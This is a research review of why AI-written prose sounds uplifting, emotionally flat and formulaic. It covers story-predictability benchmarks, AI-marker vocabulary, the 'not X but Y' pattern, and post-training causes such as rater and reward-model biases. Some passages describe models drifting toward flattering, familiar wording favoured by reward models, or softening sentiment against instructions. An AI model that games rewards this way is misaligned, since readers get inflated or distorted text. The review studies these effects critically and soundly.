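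GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in early 2025, and a prompt that gives only a nationality is likely to produce national clichés. Rettberg and Wigers also had no matching human stories. They mention that Hallmark films were already very similar to each other before AI, so a comparison with human stories of that kind might have shown little difference.

In *StoryScope*, the 2026 models more often ended a plot with a character who understands or accepts something. Such an ending resolves the story but can still be sad, as when a widow accepts that her husband is dead. None of the 30 features that best separated human from AI stories concerns whether the ending is happy. This hints that happy endings are no longer the clearest mark of AI fiction, though the list was limited to features that a model had proposed. GPT-5.4 tended to leave reconciliations between characters partial or ambiguous.

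When people and models write a story together, the model seems to make it slightly more positive. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) reports an average valence of 0.004 for the model's turns and −0.089 for the people's, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The standard deviations were almost identical, at 0.397 and 0.403, so the model's turns were about as varied in valence as the people's.

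There is stronger evidence that newer models resolve uncertainty too early. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stopped at each sentence of a story, starting a tenth of the way through, and had a model write 100 guesses at the ending. A second model compared each guess with the actual ending. The score is the share of wrong guesses, so 0.6 means 60 of the 100 were wrong.

| Stories | Average over the story | Last fifth of the story |
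|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Workshops | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| StoryStar | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.694 | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.185 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.606 | 0.137 |

In the last fifth of the *New Yorker* stories, most guesses were still wrong, while almost four-fifths were right in the leading models' stories. Tension also fell faster after rising in the models' stories. When a *New Yorker* story became harder to predict, it kept an average of 52% of that unpredictability at the lowest point in the next ten steps, compared with 23% for the models' stories. The gap was again smaller between the models and amateurs, and GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than the workshop writers in the last fifth.

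A story may be predictable to a model but not to a person. AI stories resemble one another, down to their names and settings. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that 88% of 20,000 stories by four models contained at least one of the same 11 words. A model may therefore predict another model's ending more easily than a human reader would. Sui and colleagues asked five expert readers to rate the tension in six stories, and the ratings broadly followed the scores (rank correlation 0.66). But a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with six stories, and the test included no human-written ones.

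Models resolve stories early partly by default, and better planning can change this. Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 break a published story down into its main steps, adapt them to a new idea and plan what to withhold from the reader at each step. Its score for the last fifth rose from 0.137 to 0.340. Emotional intensity may be harder to steer. *SENSE* (2026) describes a system that instructs a model when to make the emotional arc of an interactive story rise or fall. The instructions changed the stories' valence, but arousal stayed largely at the model's usual level.

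## Which words and phrases make AI text sound inspirational?

Readers who complain about the tone of AI text often point to single words, such as "testament", "vibrant" and "transformative". These are among the words and phrases that appear far more often in AI text than in comparable human text. Some of them are uplifting, but many, including "delve", express no feeling.

### Comparing a model's words with people's

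To show that a word is typical of AI, researchers need to know how often people would have used it in the same place. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, cut each one near the middle and had GPT-4.1-mini write the second half. Juzek then counted how many of the model's halves and how many of the original halves contained each word within a 12-word stretch. With equal numbers of human and model halves, the measure comes to

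log prevalence ratio = ln [(model count + ½) / (human count + ½)]

In English, "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human halves and 5,180 of the model's. Adding 0.5 to each count gives a ratio of 5,180.5 / 16.5, or about 314. The word's score is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 5.75. A word that people and the model used equally often would score 0.

Adding a half to each count prevents division by zero. People never used "additionally" in these stretches and the model used it 421 times, which gives a ratio of 843 and a score of 6.74. "Additionally" therefore ranks above "emphasize", although the model used "emphasize" 12 times as often. Using ratios pushes words that people hardly ever use up the ranking. Subtracting one share from the other would put "emphasize" far ahead, with a gap of 5.2 percentage points against 0.4 for "additionally".

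Some of the difference may come from the task. The model had to finish a journalist's sentence without knowing the fact reported in its second half, and a vague ending such as "emphasizing the need for cooperation" is safe. Spelling may matter too, since four of the ten top-ranked English words end in "-ize" and many British newspapers write "-ise". That could affect "revitalize", which the model used 44 times and people never did, but it can hardly explain the gap for "emphasize".

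### Comparing words with a forecast

A second method needs no text from a model. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) borrowed it from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. They used 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 to calculate the share that contained each word in each year. They then drew a straight line through each word's shares in 2021 and 2022, extended it to 2024, and compared this forecast with the actual share.

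They report both the ratio of a word's actual share of abstracts to its forecast share and the gap between the two. "Delves" was 28 times as common as forecast, but it is a rare word. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was unremarkable, but its actual share exceeded the forecast by 5.2 percentage points, or about one extra abstract in every 19.

Scientific vocabulary also changes for ordinary reasons. "Zika" was 40 times as common as forecast in 2017, and the pandemic produced 190 excess words in 2021, nearly all of which described the subject of the research. In 2024 there were 454 excess words, and 379 of them were style words that could appear in a paper on any subject. Two-thirds of these style words were verbs and 14% were adjectives.

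The gap also gives a minimum for how many authors used AI. From combinations of these words, Kobak and colleagues estimate that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts were processed with a language model. A follow-up paper, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), shows why the true figure is higher. By December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against a forecast of 33%. Out of 100 abstracts, 67 would have lacked the word without AI, and 17 of those now had it. Even if every AI-edited abstract contained "these", at least 17 of the 67, or about a quarter, must have been edited with AI. Using sets of words that nearly every AI-edited paper should contain, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of full papers from that month showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

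The forecast method can't distinguish AI-written text from text by people who have picked up AI's vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues expect the effect of people picking up that vocabulary to be much smaller and slower.

### Praise, promotion and hopeful endings

Word frequencies show which words are typical but reveal little about what those words do in a sentence. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing is useful for that. Volunteer editors who look for undisclosed AI text in the encyclopedia compiled it from real edits. It records what experienced editors notice, so it doesn't show how common each habit is. The table sorts some of its entries by function.

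| Function | Examples |
|---|---|
| Claiming significance | "testament", "pivotal moment", "enduring", "indelible mark" |
| Promoting | "vibrant", "nestled", "boasts a", "groundbreaking", "renowned" |
| Ending hopefully | "Despite these challenges", "Future Outlook" |
| Replacing a plain description with a grander one | "not just X, but Y" |
| Neutral | "additionally", "delve", "interplay" |

Claims of significance appear even beside routine facts such as population figures. One edit gave the population of an Algerian town as about 56,998, "creating a lively community within its borders". Hopeful endings tend to follow a formula in which the subject has strengths, faces challenges and will overcome them. An edit about Korattur, a neighbourhood in India, listed its urban problems and concluded that it "continues to thrive". Another used the same formula for pyroelectric materials, which generate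 a voltage when their temperature changes.

The editors suggest that this praise replaces facts. In their example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry", a grander phrase that could describe hundreds of people. They warn that people write promotional prose too, and that models learned these phrases from human writing.

Neutral words often help make claims sound grand. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) examined the full text of biomedical papers and found that "underscore" was the most frequent of the AI-associated terms it tracked, and the one most likely to appear alongside the others. It typically appears in phrases like "These findings underscore the importance", which make the findings sound weighty even though the verb itself has no positive feeling.

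### How much of the vocabulary is positive?

Published lists suggest that most stock AI vocabulary in scientific writing is neutral. Kobak and colleagues picked ten common words that together were a good indicator of AI use: "across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within". Only "enhancing" is clearly favourable, though "comprehensive" and "insights" are mildly so.

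Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found a similar pattern in 2.5 million full papers from five disciplines. Of 14,484 words, 796 became much more common after 2022. The ten with the strongest increases include "underscore", "emphasize", "establish" and "confirm", but also the more negative-sounding "complicate" and "underexplore". "Elevate" sounds uplifting, but in medical papers it often describes a rise in something like blood pressure.

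Juzek's English news list is more promotional, with words that would suit an advertisement. Its top ten includes "revolutionize", "revitalize", "captivated", "streamline" and "personalize". A model completing news stories evidently has more room for this language than a scientist describing research.

*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracks 80 such terms in journals from MDPI, a large open-access publisher. The table gives the percentage of abstracts that contained some of them.

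| Word | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| enhance | 3.1 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| crucial | 3.3 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| robust | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| innovative | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| underscore | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| transformative | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| groundbreaking | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Use of the most inspirational words grew quickly, but they remain rare. "Transformative," for example, became about ten times as common but still appears in fewer than one in a hundred abstracts.

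Sentiment lexicons miss much of this vocabulary. VADER leaves out neutral words, so "additionally" and "these" should add nothing to a score. labMT lists only common words and may not include a rare one such as "delves". Raters also judged each word by itself. Someone who sees "tapestry" alone will probably think of a wall hanging, but AI text is more likely to use the word figuratively, as in a Wikipedia edit that described the "rich tapestry" of Somali cooking.

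A single highly rated word has little effect on a text's average score. If labMT rated "transformative" 7 out of 9, using it once in place of a neutral word, rated 5, would raise a 250-word abstract's score by (7 − 5) / 250, or 0.008. A reader may remember the word, but a gap like the 0.39 points between real Bangladeshis and the models imitating them must come mostly from other differences. One such word could have a stronger effect on the VADER score of a short sentence.

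AI also displaces some words. Bekkerman and colleagues found that 199 words declined significantly after 2022, with "good" declining the most. VADER counts "good" as positive, so replacing it with grander words that VADER doesn't score will lower a text's VADER score while making the text sound more inspirational to readers.

### The same ideas in other languages

Juzek ranked the words in each of the 34 languages separately, then looked for shared meanings among the top 200. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" appeared in 24 languages, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" or "groundbreaking", such as Finnish "innovatiivinen" and Indonesian "inovatif", in 18. Words in the first two groups present something as significant, and only those in the third are openly promotional. Juzek matched the words using Google Translate and informal checks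 by proficient speakers, so another researcher might get slightly different totals. In a separate test using numerical representations of meaning, the lists also resembled one another more than chance would predict.

Juzek also tested whether these words had become more common in published news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the combined frequency of each language's top 20 words rose in 26 languages and fell in eight, an average increase of 15.1%. It rose 25.5% in English and 88.9% in Romanian but fell 33.2% in Persian. For the top 50 words, the average increase was 9.9%. Words that people and the model used at the same rate became 4.5% less common on average.

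These figures are weak evidence about whether news has become more inspirational. Each language's total adds up all 20 words, so common ones such as "emphasize" probably affect it much more than "revitalize" does. The mix of news sites in the collection also changed from year to year, which could explain some of the rises and falls, and Juzek had no information about where individual sentences came from.

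The lists describe GPT models better than AI in general. Juzek's English ranking correlated at 0.85 with one from Claude Haiku but at only 0.46 with one from Gemini.

### "Not a course" but "a journey"

Some of the most recognisable AI phrasing uses ordinary words and relies on sentence structure for its effect. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studies lines such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Epanorthosis is the classical name for revising what one has just said to strengthen, soften or withdraw it. Cicero used it against Catiline, exclaiming that the man was still alive and then correcting himself to say that he was even coming into the Senate. In the AI version, the writer rejects a plain description that nobody had proposed and offers a grander one. The journalist Alex Mahadevan gives another example in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose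 diverges from human writing and why it matters*: "AI in journalism isn't just a tool, it's a revolution."

Boggia counted "not X, but Y" and similar patterns in English texts by people and by three sizes of Claude. The table gives the number per 10,000 words.

| Genre | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |
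| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Claude used the figure about twice as often as people did in speeches and about a sixth as often in informal answers. The other differences could easily be due to chance. Even these two would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres, as Boggia acknowledges. The human speeches are also old, with Lincoln, Jefferson and Theodore Roosevelt among the speakers, and the human essays are all from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*.

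The detector is a bigger problem. In a check on Italian text, 82% of the passages it flagged in AI writing were real corrections, compared with only 17% in human writing. People mostly use "not X but Y" for ordinary contrast, as in "not on Monday but on Tuesday". Boggia did not validate the English detector separately. If it makes the same errors, and if we ignore the corrections it misses, Claude's speeches would contain about 27 real corrections per 10,000 words, roughly eleven times the 2.5 in human speeches. In informal answers, the rates would be about 1.1 for Claude and 1.4 for humans, so the apparent underuse would almost disappear. Claude's overuse in speeches is therefore more believable than its underuse in informal answers.

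Boggia also tried several ways to reduce the figure in Italian, again measured per 10,000 words.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, arguments | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Choosing the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Adapter trained on preferences | 60.3 | 68.9 |
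| Adapter trained on plain examples | 75.4 | 1.7 |

Instructing Claude to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern worked well for speeches and arguments, but the fall in promotional text was not statistically significant. Boggia trained two adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. The adapter trained on pairs of better and worse answers made the pattern slightly more common, while the one trained on plain examples almost eliminated it.

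Boggia argues that models should match the human rate of corrections in each genre, since a real correction can be useful in an argument. The adapter makes this partly possible because its strength can be adjusted. At three-quarters strength, the model's arguments contained 12.3 corrections per 10,000 words, close to a human rate of about 12. But that human rate comes from a single Italian author, Cesare Beccaria, and the same setting removed every correction from speeches.

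These trials are small, and their starting scores vary widely. Promotional text began at 32.3 in one test and 82.1 in another. When Boggia chose the best of six drafts, the same detector picked the draft and scored it, so a low score was partly a result of the selection. Boggia did not measure whether any of the methods changed the content of the texts.

### Marker words rise and fall

"Delve" was nearly absent from scientific papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. Bekkerman and colleagues found 71 words with this pattern, including "realm", "endeavor" and "intricate". *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-typical words also spiked around 2024 and then faded in 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) compares three-year periods in scientific abstracts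 and finds that many more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any of the eight earlier periods, while words about research topics changed much less.

Writers may be avoiding words that have become known as signs of AI. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline just after researchers publicly identified them as such signs in March and April 2024. Newer models also use them less, according to *Beyond Via* (2026). The two causes are hard to separate in published text, because a paper without "delve" could come from an author who avoids the word or from a newer model.

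Wikipedia's editors group the vocabulary by model generation. Their list for GPT-4, covering 2023 to mid-2024, has about 20 entries, including "tapestry", "testament" and "vibrant". Their list for GPT-5, from mid-2025, has only "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" and "showcasing", plus phrases that stress how much press coverage someone has received. They describe older models as blatantly positive and newer ones as more subtly so. In the MDPI abstracts, use of "crucial" had begun to fall by 2025 and use of "enhance" was still rising, which fits the editors' account, but "transformative" and "underscore" were also still rising, which does not. Papers often appear months after they are written, so some of the 2025 abstracts may reflect older models.

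People also adopt AI vocabulary. The Reuters Institute describes research by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, who found that "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" became more common in conversational podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. Speakers in unscripted conversations are unlikely to be reading out AI text. Juzek, interviewed by the Reuters Institute, considers AI a plausible cause but says ordinary language change is hard to rule out.

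Both habits make fixed word lists less reliable, because a list that includes "delve" can flag people who have picked up the word and miss models that have dropped it. Long lists of ordinary words seem to stay useful longer than short lists of famous ones. Holzwarth and colleagues used the 379 style words from 2024 and still found that the excess grew through December 2025, probably because few authors think to avoid a word like "these". However, their forecast is based on trends from 2018 to 2022, so it becomes less reliable each year.

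Inspirational words are especially likely to become dated because readers notice and mock them. A researcher who counted only "tapestry" and "testament" might conclude that AI text had become plainer since 2024, even if it is now just as uplifting but uses "enhance" and a hopeful last sentence instead.

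## Why do language models write this way, and what changes it?

Post-training is the best-supported cause of emotional flatness and of the sameness of AI stories. The cause of positivity is less clear. Some of the positivity may come from base models' training text. Other possible causes are human raters, reward models, developers' instructions and safety training. Several of these could contribute at once, and a cause of flatness need not also cause positivity.

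### The text a base model learns from

Human writing leans positive, so a model that imitated it perfectly would lean positive to the same degree. Pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, could make a model more positive than people only if the training text were more positive than the human writing used for comparison (because it included a lot of advertising, for instance) or if the model amplified the positivity in that text.

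Pretraining does not explain flatness well. In the story-continuation study, OLMo's base model wrote about as many angry sentences as the human authors or more, and in the *New Yorker* stories the surplus of neutral sentences appeared only after post-training. Li and colleagues suspect that emotionally charged genres are overrepresented on the web. Their result is weaker evidence about positivity, since a base model could continue a quarrel faithfully and still write cheerfully when the prompt sets no mood.

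Limited evidence suggests that one kind of positivity bias exists before post-training. Marks and Vollberg asked models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). People in the same task rate gains and losses about equally strongly. Eight of nine assistants rated gains more strongly than equal losses, and the ninth gave mixed results. Gemini 3 Flash gave large wins the top score but put large losses only about halfway to the bottom. The only base model in the study, Llama 3.1 405B, also rated gains more strongly, giving about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it.

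Marks and Vollberg call the base-model result preliminary. The positive lean also depends on how the question is asked. When two of the assistants rated all the sums in a single list, the lean disappeared in one and reversed in the other. Giving a high rating to winning five pounds is also quite different from writing a cheerful essay.

Pretraining may also make prose more predictable. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) finds that professional writing is already about twice as unpredictable as the writing of base models. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, instruction tuning raised that ratio from 2.21 to 3.90. The paper treats post-training as the main amplifier of the gap but not its only cause, and suggests that the way developers clean training text may leave too little ambiguous literary prose in it. However, writing can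 be unpredictable without being emotional, as a list of random objects is.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who compare answers favour familiar text, and that training then narrows what a model writes. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and judge easily read text to be truer and better. The paper writes the reward for an answer as

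r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. r_true is how well the answer does its job, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model assigns to that answer, and ε is noise. The weight α is how much familiarity adds to the reward. If α is zero, raters judge only the quality of the answer.

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. The more probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings: α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. But the more probable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised, and raters would be right to reward that.

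Preference tuning raises the reward while a penalty, β, keeps the model close to where it started. The best solution to that trade-off is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any α above zero makes γ larger than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Take three equally good openings for the baker's story, to which the base model gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With γ at 2, they become 78%, 20% and 2%. With γ at 4, they become 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%. (The measured values of α can't go straight into this formula, because they come from probabilities per token, meaning per word or part of a word, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.)

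The formula doesn't include valence, so it would make a grim answer more common if that answer was the usual one. A preference for familiar answers can therefore explain why stories resemble each other, but it explains their positivity only where the familiar answer is already positive.

OLMo's figures allow a check on whether familiarity explains flatness. Before preference tuning, 35% of its sentences in the *New Yorker* continuations were neutral and 26% showed surprise or curiosity. If we treat the emotion labels as answers and set γ at 2, the formula implies that those shares would rise to about 55% and 30%. After tuning, neutral sentences did become more common, but surprise fell by about half. Familiarity therefore accounts for the extra neutral sentences more easily than for the missing surprise. The check is crude because the formula applies to whole answers, and a story with few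 surprised sentences may be more probable overall even if such sentences are individually common.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models, on some datasets, produce text more varied than the text they are meant to match, so a loss of variety is not inevitable either.

### A small preference for certain words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters could be responsible for stock vocabulary. They gave the base and assistant versions of a small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and compared the endings the models wrote. The words that increased most in the assistant's endings included "nuanced", "firstly", "reliance" and "underscore". The assistant used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly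 more often than the human authors did.

That places the habit in post-training, but the assistant had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human preferences. To test those preferences directly, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of short abstracts with the same content and similar length, one with many of the assistant's favoured words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices, of which 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the words.

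Training can turn so slight a preference into a strong habit. Under the usual model of such choices, the chance of choosing one answer over another is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

where d is the difference in reward. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a d of about 0.096. Preference tuning multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(d/β). If β is 0.1, that comes to about 2.6, so a model that used to write the two versions equally often would write the wordier one 72% of the time.

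Whether the preference exists is less certain. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them and each pair of abstracts came up more than 100 times. A second analysis allows for this, but its reported significance test compares the preference with zero, when it should be compared with 50%. The analysis's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could well be due to chance.

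The words are also more academic than upbeat, so the study offers some evidence on why models write "underscore" but very little on why they might write "vibrant". Raters did not favour every word on the list. They chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", perhaps because the word had begun to stand out.

### Which words reward models score highest

Researchers can also directly examine which responses reward models score highly. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. The table gives examples from two reward models by the same developer.

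| Built on | Among the highest scores | Among the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE", "JOY" | "murderers", "massacres", "Hitler", "ransomware" |
| Llama 3.2 | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "imagination", "Opportunity" | ".assertFalse", ".setText", "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

The top words on each list are uplifting, but the question invited that. When Christian and colleagues asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher than positive ones. This counts against the idea that reward models push every answer towards positivity, because a model that simply favoured cheerful words would have scored them higher for both questions. However, one-word answers can't show how reward models would score a condolence letter or a bleak story.

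With the positive questions, most of the reward models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and the pattern tended to reverse with the negative question. Christian and colleagues note that developers usually ask raters which answer is better, not which is worse, and suggest that this wording may make reward models more sensitive to degrees of good than to degrees of bad.

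Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the effect was significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". This fits the claim that familiar wording is rewarded, and suggests that part of the bias comes from the base model underlying the reward model rather than from raters.

In a follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The two base models already differed in the same way. When the researchers trained their own reward models from both base models on identical preference data,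 the difference appeared again and was hard to remove with more training.

So the same raters can produce different reward models, and pretraining can influence tone even through a stage designed to capture human preferences. This influence may affect whether an assistant sounds tender or triumphant, but since "love" and "freedom" are both positive, it is little evidence of whether the assistant sounds more positive than a person.

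### Safety training and the lighthouse keeper

Safety training teaches a model to refuse or avoid harmful material. It might also make the model's writing blander if it discourages violence, cruelty and despair wherever they occur. The low scores for "murderers" and "massacres" are consistent with this. Christian and colleagues also think safety examples explain the low scores for minority groups, because words for those groups often appear in answers that raters rejected.

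*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno, examines where models get the 11 words that turn up in most of their stories, including "Elias", "lighthouse", "keeper" and "clockmaker". "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the AI stories, compared with 2.7 in contemporary novels and 4.0 in the fiction in OLMo's pretraining data. The name is more common in the stories used for OLMo's post-training, at 52.7 per million, but still far less common than in the AI stories.

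Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% of the stories in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in preference tuning and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. This suggests the later stages may be responsible, and Hamilton and Mimno point to preference data in their abstract. However, they counted only the accepted answer in each preference pair. If lighthouse keepers were equally common in the rejected answers, raters did not favour them. Generating stories from the model after each stage would show more directly when Elias became common.

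Many of the other post-training stories were fan fiction, crude comedy or adult material, which the finished OLMo seldom writes. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment may steer models towards the safest examples in their training data, but they leave this explanation for others to test. A story about a lighthouse keeper is very safe in this sense because it has no copyrighted characters or sexual content. The highest share of such stories, 22.8%, was in WildGuardMix, a collection of safety examples, but that is only about 23 of 101 stories.

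Safety training may teach models to avoid hostility without removing dark feeling in general. The finished OLMo lost anger, annoyance and disgust, the feelings closest to the abuse that safety training discourages. But it wrote slightly more fear and sadness than the human authors, and most of Gemini's stories in *StoryScope* had a bleak setting.

### How post-training changed Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found a similar pattern inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

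They then gave prompts to both the base model and the finished assistant, and measured how active each vector was just before the reply. Post-training made the vectors for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad more active. It made those for playful, exuberant and enthusiastic less active, along with those for spiteful and obstinate. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally charged questions (correlation 0.90). Sofroniew and colleagues describe the overall change as a move towards lower valence and arousal.

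The replies also changed. When told that it was basically perfect, the base model replied, "I'm flattered by your kind words", before disagreeing, whereas the finished assistant replied that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable".

Lower arousal fits the idea that post-training flattens emotion. It also matches the pattern in OLMo's stories, although the two studies used quite different methods. Lower valence is the opposite of what we would expect if post-training caused a positivity bias. Claude's developers may have deliberately trained it to be less enthusiastic, as Sofroniew and colleagues suggest, so post-training could have made other companies' models more enthusiastic.

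The researchers compared Claude with a base model, not with people, so Claude might still be more upbeat than a human writer. They also chose prompts suited to an assistant, such as questions about loneliness, flattery and Claude's own replacement, so the results may not predict the tone of a product description. Finally, they assume that each vector means the same thing in the base model as in the finished one, and support this with other evidence that the model's internal patterns stayed stable.

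### Asking for something else

If a different prompt restores what is missing, the model can still write that way. The simplest requests have had mixed results. Telling a model to preserve the sentiment of tweets did not stop it from softening them, and giving GPT-5.2 personas that swear did not make its Reddit comments as negative as people's. Instructions seem to work better against a particular habit, such as the "not X, but Y" pattern, than against a general mood.

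*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a prompt that follows from its theory. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to give the most typical joke. When it is asked for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a varied list. The paper reports that this method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompting did and raised human evaluators' scores by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety with no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and more capable models benefited more.

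Much of the base model's range evidently survives post-training. That doesn't prove that raters' tastes suppressed it, since the same prompt might work no matter what had narrowed the answers. More varied answers also don't necessarily have more emotional range, because five different jokes about coffee can all be equally cheerful.

### Training for variety

Developers can also change what preference tuning rewards. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of deviation, or how much an answer differs from the other answers to the same prompt. If nine of ten stories about a bakery end in reconciliation and the tenth, a good one, ends in a lawsuit, the method makes the model learn more from the tenth. The model can then learn to write good stories without making them all alike.

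This treats the narrowing as a fault in the training objective, but correcting the objective may not make emotion more varied. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still lost variety in models whose training was meant to preserve it. Earlier studies had judged such training by variety in words or in numerical representations of meaning. A set of stories can vary in both while every plot dips and recovers at the same points, so researchers who want to reduce emotional flatness will have to measure emotion.

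*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) intervenes earlier in training, by continuing the pretraining of a base model on creative writing. It then restores the model's ability to follow instructions, using the difference between the weights of the original assistant and the original base model, and finally applies reinforcement learning. The reasoning is that reinforcement learning can only build on what the base model can produce. If models trained this way wrote stories with a wider emotional range than models given only the same reinforcement learning, that would be evidence that the original training text contributed to the flatness.

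### Planning how the reader should feel

A different approach leaves the writing model unchanged and tells it what effect to aim for. Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, trained a model on human stories and stand-up comedy to predict how suspenseful or funny the next passage should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.5-27B then writes six versions of the passage. GPT-5.4-mini scores them, the system keeps the version closest to the target, and the cycle repeats.

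Their comedy example shows that prose can be flat without being neutral, because constant jokes leave as little range as constant calm. By default, Qwen put a punchline in nearly every passage, whereas the human comedian used some passages to set one up.

With the planned targets, the rise and fall of suspense and humour came 12 to 35% closer to that of the human originals, and the stories stayed largely coherent. Adding an example story to the prompt improved the match by less than 5%, when it helped at all, and explicit instructions did not improve it consistently. Training the writing model directly on stories sometimes matched the new system's results, but made the stories up to 30% less coherent.

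The 12 to 35% figure probably overstates the system's performance. GPT-5.4-mini both chose the passages and provided the scores for the final comparison, so the system could do well partly by matching that model's judgement. The measure also keeps only the closest of ten attempts at each story. Ratings from ten people broadly agreed with the model's scores, but passages less than 10 points apart were hard to tell apart. The main comparison between methods uses the model's scores, not readers' preferences.

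Still, an unmodified GPT-5.5 wrote more uneven stories when given a target, much as Claude's endings stayed less predictable when it had a plan. This suggests that assistants can vary the intensity of a story but don't do so by default. One of the comparisons also suggests that preference tuning plays a part. SWAG, an earlier system, uses a trained model to choose a writing instruction for each passage. It made stories match human ones less closely, and removing its preference-tuning stage partly reversed this effect.

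### Written instructions and the cost of warmth

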